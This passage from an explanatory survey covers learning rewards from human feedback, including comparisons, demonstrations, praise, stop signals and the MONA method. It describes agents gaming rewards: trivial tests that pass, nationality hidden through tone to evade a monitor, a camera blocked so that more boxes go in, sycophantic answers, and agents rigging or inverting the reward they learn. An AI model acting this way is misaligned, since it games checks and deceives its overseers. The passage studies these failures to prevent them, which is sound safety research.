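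where the sum runs over the trajectories τ′ that rank below τ. Their motive was a different weakness of reward-rational choice. A demonstration is supposed to be a choice from all possible behaviour, which is usually far too large a set to compute with, and the original formula has no natural way to express a ranking or a demonstration of what to avoid. LEOPARD uses only trajectories that the system has actually observed. It ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does and bad ones below.

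The convention of ranking demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour is reasonable for a clumsy agent. It seems less reasonable once the agent has caught up with its teacher, because the ranking applies to the agent's future behaviour as well as its current behaviour. A person who sees the agent do better than they did would need to use another kind of feedback, such as a comparison, to say so.

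### Which signal a person chose to send

Independence also breaks down when a person can choose among several kinds of feedback. If a robot has only an off switch, pressing it means that stopping was better than carrying on. If the person could also have pushed the arm onto another path, pressing the switch suggests that no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this selection of a kind of feedback the meta-choice, and model it as another Boltzmann choice:

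P(kind i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ · E[r(ξ) | kind i]),

where the expectation covers the behaviour that would result if the person used that kind of feedback, mistakes included, and β₀ expresses how well they choose among kinds.

Suppose a robot is heading for a goal worth 2, and every path that a person could push it onto crosses lava. Crossing the lava subtracts either 1 or 6, so correcting the robot is worth +1 or −4, and switching it off is worth 0. With β₀ = 1, the person switches the robot off with probability 0.27 if the lava penalty is 1 and 0.98 if it is 6. The choice to switch it off rather than correct it is therefore, by itself, evidence for the larger penalty, with a likelihood ratio of 3.7.

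Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and a person could switch it off or correct it. When every correction led through lava, a robot that accounted for the meta-choice became surer that lava was bad. When a safe correction existed and the person used it, this robot learned more about the goal's value, because the person could have switched it off instead. The robot that accounted for the meta-choice lost less reward in new environments than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew with β₀.

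A second simulation gave the robot the wrong β₀. If the person weighed up the kinds of feedback to some degree, errors in β₀ changed the robot's beliefs very little. If the person picked a kind at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative formed badly distorted beliefs and lost much more reward. Real users may choose more randomly than they seem to. For example, someone might press the off switch because it is within reach, or never correct the arm because nobody told them they could. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that the choice is informative for people who seem poor at choosing among kinds, but a robot would first have to identify those people.

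### Experiments with several streams

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which assign a value to a group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between two descriptions. They trained a separate reward model for each kind, using a dataset of 10,000 items.

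Several kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. The result for descriptions calls for some caution because the simulation produced each one by averaging the true reward over a group of states and actions, which comes close to giving the learner the true reward directly. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be difficult to collect from people.

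They also combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the six reward models, with and without extra weight for the more confident ones. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination did as well as the best single kind. In Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. One weakness of averaging separately trained models is that they may use different reward scales, because comparisons don't determine the scale.

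The study also found that the correlation between a learned reward and the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the trained agent performed. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert level with learned rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't establish that the agent has learned what the person values.

The usual way to combine demonstrations and preferences is to train on the demonstrations and then fine-tune on the preferences. Brown and colleagues argue that the model may then forget what it learned only from the demonstrations. They too used simulated feedback to test LEOPARD, which learns from both kinds throughout training, with 16 random seeds for each setting. LEOPARD outperformed the usual method when feedback was limited. It also often did better with a mixture of feedback than with a single kind.

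*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines different kinds of feedback without averaging them. One neural network represents a probability distribution over the reward for each action, and demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals each have a likelihood that depends on this shared reward. The method doesn't need a hand-set weight for each kind of feedback, but someone still has to supply noise parameters such as β.

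Their treatment of stops uses more of the signal than a press of the off switch did in Jeon and colleagues' model, because the time of the stop matters. At time τ, the person intervenes with probability

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ(t)),

where the sum runs over the steps t up to τ. Δ(t) is how much worse the agent's action at step t was than the best one, λ is the person's impatience, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old mistakes fade. With λ = ρ = 0.5, a mistake that costs 2 leads to a stop at once with probability 0.63, and at the next step, if the person let it pass, with probability 0.39.

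Baur and colleagues tested four kinds of simulated feedback in three grid worlds and three control tasks. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. In the first two score columns, each kind of feedback has its full allocation, so the combination has more feedback in total than any single kind. In the last three columns, all entries for a given environment use the same total number of feedback items.

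| Environment | Best single kind | All four | Best single kind, equal total | Best pair, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
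| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

When each kind of feedback kept its full allocation, combining all four beat the best single kind in every grid world. When the total amount of feedback was held equal, the combination had no advantage in the cliff grid and did clearly worse than the best single kind in the other two. Demonstrations plus ratings did best in the cliff and sparse grids. The grid scores are noisy, with standard errors of up to about 12 points, but the pattern suggests that much of the original gain came from having more feedback. Two control tasks were too easy to separate the methods, and in LunarLander demonstrations alone did best under both conditions.

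The search used the true reward to score each way of dividing the total among the streams, but a learner with real users would not have that reward to tune against. These results may therefore somewhat overstate how well every method works.

The case for joint inference over averaging looks stronger. When Baur and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and averaged them, the averaged model scored 54.9 in the cliff grid and 47.3 in the trap grid, compared with 100.0 and 95.3 for the joint method.

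They also tested how a wrong β affects the learner's score. In one test, simulated people answered comparisons almost at random (β = 0.01) while the learner assumed β = 5. In the cliff grid, this lowered the score of a learner with only comparisons from 59.2 to 46.9, and that of a learner with all four streams from 100.0 to 90.3. Distorted ratings or stops did not hurt the four-stream learner, but its score dropped to 38.1 when the demonstrations had a β of 0.1 and the learner assumed 10.

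Each grid world had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The demonstration outweighed the other 384 items because the model treats each of its steps as a separate choice among actions, and an assumed β of 10 makes each choice close to infallible. The formula was meant to weight the demonstration automatically, and it did, but it gave it the wrong weight.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

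A developer who can collect only one kind of feedback would want the most informative kind, but published results seem to conflict on which that is. In the rug world, one demonstration rules out more reward functions than one comparison. But Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

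The proof concerns a person who never errs and has answered every possible comparison. A perfect demonstration shows that the demonstrated path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. This amounts to a set of comparisons, so a complete set of comparisons includes everything that demonstrations could convey. It also ranks the second-best path against the third-best, which no demonstration of optimal behaviour does. Corrections and stops are likewise special cases of comparisons. Comparisons are strictly more informative only if some of the extra rankings don't already follow from the other feedback, which Larian and colleagues assume.

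The order changes when the number of items is limited. A six-step demonstration with four possible moves at each step implies 18 comparisons between the move taken and those not taken, while a comparison implies one. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random items of each kind in a small grid with two features and measured the share of possible reward weights that still fit the feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest share for every number of items. Comparisons came close only with 15 or more items, and corrections and stops levelled off well above both.

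The two results are therefore compatible, since one is about how much a learner could learn from unlimited perfect feedback and the other is about how much the next piece of feedback adds. Jeon and colleagues had already found a practical version of this when they let a learner choose between asking for a demonstration or a comparison, over ten questions in 25-by-25 grid worlds. Demonstrations were more useful early on, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

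All of this assumes competent demonstrators. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people act very suboptimally, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations, even when both have the same rationality level β.

The environment can matter more than the kind of feedback. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited perfect feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment allows trade-offs that never arise in the first, as in the examples of the overnight flights and the lava. In a lava grid, the learner learned more from randomly chosen stop signals than from randomly chosen comparisons, because most stops occurred just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Larian and colleagues also designed an algorithm that picks which environments to teach in, which reduced the loss in unseen environments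 to zero or nearly zero. But the algorithm's teacher already knows the true reward function, which people usually can't write down.

### Errors that no β describes

The most serious objection to this approach is the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised against the Boltzmann model, that human errors are systematic. The model uses β to describe a person who errs more often when the options are close in value and is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose instead that users are drawn to long answers because length looks like effort. Suppose also that β = 1 and the kind of answer that is better for each user is worth 2 more than the other. If the pull is strong enough that users who are better off with short answers choose them only 40 percent of the time, the same pull makes users who are better off with long answers choose them 99 percent of the time. To fit these choices with β alone,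 the agent would need a value of −0.2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second. It doesn't know which group it is dealing with, so it has no single value to use.

A larger sample makes this worse. Suppose a user from the first group picks the long answer 60 times out of 100. If the agent assumes β = 0.1, it puts the odds that this user prefers long answers at 55 to 1, but if it assumes β = 1, it puts them above 10¹⁷ to 1.

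A well-chosen β can plausibly limit the damage over a modest amount of feedback, since a low β keeps the agent from becoming confident too soon. Ghosal and colleagues report that fitting β to human data improved reward learning even when systematic biases made people depart from the model. With enough feedback, however, any positive β leads to the wrong answer in this example.

Where possible, it is better to include the bias in the likelihood. Baur and colleagues' method accepts any kind of feedback for which someone can write a likelihood. If the agent knew about the pull towards length, it would treat a long pick as weak evidence that the user prefers long answers (a likelihood ratio of 1.6) and a short pick as strong evidence that the user prefers short ones (a ratio of 33). The same 100 picks would then be overwhelming evidence that the user prefers short answers. But the agent can't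 learn from the picks alone whether the pull towards length is a bias or a taste, so somebody has to tell it.

Metz and colleagues suggest that feedback from different sources can correct biases in the data. If a user picks long answers but keeps cutting them down, the edits are evidence against a preference for long answers. This works only if the sources have different biases. Ratings and comparisons from the same hurried user probably share a bias towards long answers, so the agent would mistake a repeated error for confirmation.

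The experiments so far provide little evidence about this, because simulated people supplied the feedback and most of the errors were random noise around a known true reward. Baur and colleagues say they have yet to test systematic human biases. Their learner coped with most distortions of a single feedback stream when the other three were sound, but its score in the cliff grid fell from 100.0 to 43.2 when they distorted all four at once.

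## Approval of an action or measurement of its result

When a dog steps onto the garden path and its owner says "good dog", the dog can treat the praise as something to get more of, or as a comment that the step was right. This is the earlier distinction between reward as a goal and reward as evidence. Psychologists have tested which kind of reward people have in mind when they teach.

### Praise for each good step

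In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people online to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The yard was a grid of nine tiles, with the path running up the left side and along the top to the house, and garden on the other four tiles. On each of 24 trials, a different dog made one move, and the participant responded on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to +1 and, because the trials covered every possible move, could add up the scores a dog would receive on any walk.

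One such walk follows most of the path, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. Four of its six moves are correct and two are wrong. The responses to these moves totaled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that wanted as much praise as possible would therefore repeat this loop and never enter the house. Participants didn't seem to think that dogs ignore such totals, since 92 percent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

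The loop can be even simpler. Suppose an owner gives +0.5 for each step towards the house, −0.25 for each step back and +1 for going in, which ends the walk. A dog on the last tile before the house can go in for 1, or it can step back and forth forever. If it discounts the future by a factor γ per step, going back and forth is worth

(0.5γ − 0.25) / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 12.3, so the dog stays outside. At γ = 0 the dog cares only about its next step, compares −0.25 with 1, and goes in. The owner could break the loop by punishing a backward step at least as much as she praises a forward one, or by rewarding the dog only at the door. In the experiment, 17 participants instead praised any step on the path, including steps away from the house.

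Perhaps people would notice the problem if they saw a dog exploit it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested this in 2019 with 180 people, each of whom trained one learning program for ten simulated days. Some of the programs maximised the feedback they received. Others treated it as evidence about the behaviour that the teacher wanted, which the researchers call the target policy π*. After each response f to an action a in state s, these programs updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

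P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(f | s, a, π*),

where the product runs over all the responses so far. Such a learner gains nothing from walking the loop a second time, because more praise for the same step only confirms what it already believes.

Participants taught all the programs to stay on the path, but only the programs that read feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The maximisers went back and forth collecting praise. Their teachers didn't respond by cutting the praise for intermediate steps, and they gave slightly more praise to the maximisers that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. A simulated teacher that used feedback purely as an incentive could train all the programs, so the task was not too hard. The results were much the same when the programs made no random moves and when they appeared on screen as children instead of dogs.

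This is good evidence that people's praise is a comment on the action. It would be stronger if the participants had had more time, since ten short days may not be enough to work out why a pupil isn't learning. *Punishment*, a study of how people punish one another, also supports this conclusion. Its participants expected a punishment that conveyed disapproval but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that did harm.

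### Better than usual

A comment on an action also depends on what the action is compared with. Jeon and colleagues' model of praise compares what a robot did with what its owner expected, and one obvious source of those expectations is the robot's earlier behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give different feedback for the same action depending on how the learner behaved before.

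Participants in the study trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the green tiles, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the groups' responses to its first step, given on a scale from −50 to 50.

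The team proposed that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from now on. To see what this predicts, suppose that each route is a single action, and that crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 1 and the best route 2.

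| What the dog did before | Value of its usual route | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback for the detour's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | 0 | +1 | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | 1 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | 2 | −1 | −10.8 |

For the same step, one group gave mild praise and the other two scolded. All three groups had the same instructions, but a learner that ignored its own history would conclude that they wanted different things.

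The formula fits the data only roughly. It predicts neutral feedback for a dog that repeats its usual detour, but participants scolded that dog. Their feedback did not differ significantly from what they gave the dog that had got worse. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve. The experiment shows that past behaviour affects feedback, but not that people compute an advantage.

The loops in the dog-training studies are further evidence against an exact match. In a predictable environment without discounting, the advantage of a step from s to s′ with true reward r is

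A = r + V(s′) − V(s).

Around any loop, the V terms cancel and leave only the true reward for walking in a circle, which is presumably zero or less. A trainer who gave exact advantages would therefore never give a positive total for a loop. People's praise fades as the advantage formula predicts, but more slowly. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained a single dog programmed to improve. When the dog walked the six-step loop after two perfect days, participants still gave it +0.67 in total. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the total was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people went on praising the correct steps.

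MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that learns from feedback of this kind. Many reinforcement learning systems contain a critic, a component that estimates whether each action turned out better than expected. In COACH, the person does this job. If θ stands for the parameters of the policy π, α for the learning rate and f for the person's feedback, the update is

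Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Praise makes the action more likely, scolding makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The paper shows that learning this way converges on a policy that is at least locally optimal if the feedback f equals, on average, Q(s, a) minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. A trainer can therefore be generally strict or generous, as long as the differences in feedback between actions are right.

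"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" compares COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward for the action. A trainer used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was lower than TAMER's estimate for staying still, so the praise pulled that estimate below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the praised action.

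COACH learned five behaviours on this robot, each in under two minutes. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm would interpret the feedback. Ordinary users may give feedback in different ways. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer's feedback expresses the right policy, a reward or an advantage. It also proves that a modified version converges for all three.

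As in Jeon and colleagues' model, a person's praise can fade without their tastes changing. An agent that has kept a record of its own behaviour has some chance of telling whether a trainer has changed their mind or come to expect good behaviour.

### Rewards from measured results

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that future agents should rely much less on people's judgements of their actions. They want rewards to come from the agent's experience of its environment rather than from what they call human prejudgement, a person's opinion of an action before its consequences are known. They argue that an agent rewarded according to an expert's opinion can't learn to do anything the expert would fail to recognise as good.

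The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson". Sutton claimed that the largest advances in AI have come from machines that improve themselves with a lot of computation rather than from researchers building in their own intuitions.

The standard example is the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who later saw that it was brilliant. An agent rewarded for experts' approval would have learned to avoid the move, while an agent rewarded for winning could learn to play it.

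The two signals mix different things. An overseer's approval of an action a can be written as

approval(a) = Σ P(o | a) · r(o),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P is the overseer's belief about what will happen, and r is how much each outcome is worth to them. The Go experts had r right, since they knew that winning was the point, but they had P wrong. A measured result shows which outcome occurred and so corrects P. It doesn't supply r. In Go this hardly matters, because the rules define what counts as winning.

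Sometimes measuring an action's result helps an agent learn a person's values only if she judges the action again after seeing the measurement. Suppose an assistant suggests that a user cycle to work, and she refuses. She may dislike cycling, or she may like it but believe the road is dangerous. The assistant finds that nobody has had an accident on the road in ten years. That record would be the same whether or not she likes cycling, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is no evidence about her tastes. But her reaction to seeing the record is evidence. If she would change her mind with probability 0.8 when danger was her only objection and 0.1 when she dislikes cycling, a change of mind is 8 times as likely if she likes it.

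Byrnes makes a broader objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will be built around reinforcement learning, but strongly disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems care about human welfare. In the comments, he says that good ethical thinking combines what people learn about the world by observing and reasoning with a sense of what ought to be, which comes from their social and moral instincts. On this view, an agent that learns from measurements gets better at working out what is the case but still needs another source for what ought to be.

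A designer can try to supply it by choosing what to measure. This again means writing a reward function, with the problems that brings. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects these problems to be serious again because developers write the reward functions of such agents in code, not in natural language. He is less worried about the flagrant cheating of language models in 2025. In the same discussion, he expects companies to correct it through their usual testing and adjusting, since a developer can give feedback on cheating as easily as on a wrong answer in mathematics. Another participant replies that such patches tend to work in every case developers try, and then fail in more extreme ones.

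Someone still has to decide what a passed test means, and running the test again would not settle that question. Suppose an agent solves six of ten tasks honestly, passes three by cheating and fails one. Its success rate is 90 percent if the evaluator counts the cheated tasks as successes, 60 percent if the evaluator counts them as failures, and 86 percent if the evaluator leaves them out.

### Approval based on foresight

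Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose moving in the opposite direction from Silver and Sutton. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), they argue that an agent is safer if it learns long-term plans only from an overseer's judgement and never from how the plans turn out.

They target what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through several actions that work only in combination, such as disabling a check and then doing what the check would have caught. An overseer may not recognise the combination, especially if the early steps look harmless.

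In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action that maximises

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

the immediate reward plus all the reward it expects afterwards. The second term gives it a reason to prepare a trick now that will pay off later. MONA removes this term and replaces it with the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

An agent trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but each step has to look worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it. This training also suits the way people give praise. An owner's praise keeps a dog repeating the same loop of actions only if the dog adds up future praise, which an agent trained with MONA doesn't do.

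### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards in each. In the first, a language model turned a programming problem into ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Its reward for the code was based on the share of the tests it passed.

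Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9, and the model's code would pass half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, thorough tests earn a total of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and trivial ones earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer either kind of test.

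In the experiment, the model given ordinary training learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, and then code that gave that answer without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve, and they acknowledge that this instruction may have influenced what it learned.

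The trivial tests show how an agent can make a measurement uninformative. If a wrong program passes a thorough set of tests 5 percent of the time and a correct one always passes, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 20. If every test expects the same answer, a program that always gives that answer also passes, so a pass doesn't change the odds between that program and a correct one. The measurement is accurate in both cases, but in the second the agent has guaranteed the result in advance.

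In the loan setting, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time.

Both methods produced models that almost never triggered the monitor. But the ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, because it had learned to convey the nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it presented the same income and expenses as a cause for concern. Changing the nationality label greatly reduced the ordinary model's score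 but didn't affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as a model can without that information.

The experiment shows that a reward for the final decision can push hidden information into an earlier step, but it is weak evidence about the effect of monitoring, because the monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

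The third setting was a grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed in both, which earns more reward whenever the second box takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. The approval it received came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to this approval, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, there was some planning horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

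### What foresight misses

An agent trained with MONA almost by definition earns less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This was an advantage in the programming task, where the extra reward came from trivial tests, but it would be a disadvantage in Go. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They still expect that agents trained with MONA can exceed human performance, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have come up with.

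They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They saw the method as preparation for agents whose plans people can't follow. The choice between approval and results therefore depends on how likely each kind of mistake is and how much harm it would do. A plan that an overseer can't understand may be a brilliant move or a trick, and the measured result may look equally good either way.

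MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that checks which test it is facing and returns the expected answer. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's prospects. The team proposes making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate properly, but they don't know how small the steps must be for a very capable agent.

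The overseer's foresight has to come from somewhere, and better sources tend to bring the results back in. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options:

- The overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is very safe but rules out any plan they couldn't carry out.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The team expect this to be the best choice in many cases.
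- The overseer delegates the prediction, for instance to a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.
- The overseer or the agent plays out the rest of the task in a simulator, and the approval depends on the result.
- The agent finishes the real task and the approval equals the reward it earned, which is just ordinary reinforcement learning.

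The team tested one of the later options in the loan task by giving the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and using the result as the approval. The model being trained began hiding nationality in its summaries again, because it learned to write them in a tone that swayed the frozen copy.

### Judging after the results are in

A person can also wait to see an action's results before judging it. The feedback still reflects the person's values, but they no longer have to guess the consequences. Liang and colleagues proposed a version of this in a 2025 paper on "hindsight simulation". As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the overseer sees a simulated outcome of the AI's action before giving feedback. The aim is to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to say what users want to hear.

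To see why waiting might help, suppose a user asks whether a hotel has parking. The assistant doesn't know, but 60 percent of similar hotels do. It could say "yes", or admit that it doesn't know and suggest ringing the hotel. The confident answer is worth 4 to the user if right and −6 if wrong, and admitting ignorance is worth 1. A user who is 90 percent sure the assistant is right will value the confident answer at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.

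| When the user judges | Worth of "yes" | Worth of the honest answer | Chance of preferring "yes" (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reading the answers | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| After the trip | 4 or −6, average 0 | 1 | 57% |

Hindsight corrects the user's overconfidence, so the user prefers the confident answer less often. The confident answer still wins more than half of the comparisons, although it is worth less on average, because a comparison records which answer the user preferred but not by how much. Six pleasant arrivals count for more than four disastrous ones. If users rated each outcome numerically, the confident answer would average 0 and the honest answer 1. A developer who collects hindsight judgements as comparisons would therefore need a reward model that scores the outcome as well as the answer. A thumbs-up that a user gives immediately after reading the answer has the problem in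 the first row.

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight makes multi-step reward hacking possible again, and cite the frozen model in their loan experiment as an example. In the hotel case, if the assistant also writes the trip summary on which the user later bases the rating, it can gain by leaving out the parking. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it would be safer to use foresight and address single-step problems such as sycophancy in other ways.

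Their experiment supports this concern for agents that can influence what happens between the action and the verdict. The concern is weaker for the hotel question if the user finds out about the parking by driving there. Simulated outcomes fall between these cases. An agent can't learn to exploit a real-world feature that the simulator omits, but an overseer who sees only the simulation won't learn about that feature either.

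## An agent that can choose which answer it receives

An assistant that writes the trip summary can influence the rating a user later bases on it. An agent can also influence what it learns without misleading anybody, by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Its running example is a child asking for career advice.

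The child will pursue one of two reward functions, R_B for becoming a banker or R_D for becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if it ends up with R_B and 1 if it ends up with R_D. To find out which is right, it asks either its mother or its father and treats the answer as final. A child that wants as much reward as possible would like to hear "banker". Whether it can get that answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what it already knows about them.

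### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, but not which career they favour. The right career is then a fact about the world that either parent will report, and the child can't change it by choosing between them. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. They describe a learning process ρ by the probability it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η links reward functions to environments so that, for every history,

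P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

The sum is over the possible environments μ, each of which here specifies what each parent would say. The agent's actions can help it learn which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines the reward function.

Now suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can get either answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If it asks its mother, it becomes certain of R_B, although her answer gives it no evidence. It already knew what she would say, so the likelihood ratio of her answer is 1.

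A process is unriggable if the agent can't push the result in either direction on average. Formally, from any point h_m onwards, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

Σ P(h | h_m, π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R,

must be the same for every policy π. The first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. With two careers, this means that the probability of ending up with R_B can't depend on whom the child asks.

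Ordinary Bayesian learning has this property. In the earlier example, one pick could move the assistant's belief that a user likes short answers from 0.5 to either 0.88 or 0.12, with equal probability, so its expected belief after the pick was still 0.5. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

| What the child believes about its parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
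|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In this example, the child's process is unriggable exactly when both parents are equally likely to say "banker". If the mother were 60 percent likely to say it and the father 50 percent, the child would gain 0.9 on average by asking the mother instead of the father.

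The middle row shows that equal chances don't make the process uninfluenceable. In one possible case, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of R_B while this case is still possible, so the rule η must assign R_B to the case. But if the child asks its father and hears "doctor", η must assign R_D to the same case. No rule can do both, so the two parents' answers can't be reports of a single fact about the right career.

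### Reversing the lesson

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can exploit an unriggable process. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally it earns 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can invert the reward. It then plays the same colour but earns 1 if its side fails to win. White's victory is the goal with probability 1/2 whether or not the agent inverts, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries and can lose whenever it likes, inverting raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

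The martingale condition doesn't rule this out because it only concerns averages. Inverting swaps what the agent learns from heads with what it learns from tails, and because the two are equally likely, the average stays the same.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, they can replace any unriggable process with an uninfluenceable one that has the same probability for every observation and the same average reward function after every history. For example, when all four combinations of parental answers are equally likely, the uninfluenceable process assigns 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5·R_D − 0.5·R_B if both would say "doctor", and 0.5·R_B + 0.5·R_D if they would disagree. A child that hears "banker" from its mother averages over what its father might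 have said and gets R_B, as in the original process.

This converse is less reassuring than it sounds, because the substitute process has the same best policy as the original, so the chess agent would still invert its reward. The construction adds environments in which how the coin lands depends on whether the agent inverts, so the coin has no fixed result for the agent to reverse. But a real coin lands the same way whether or not the agent inverts, and most facts about what a person wants are fixed in the same way.

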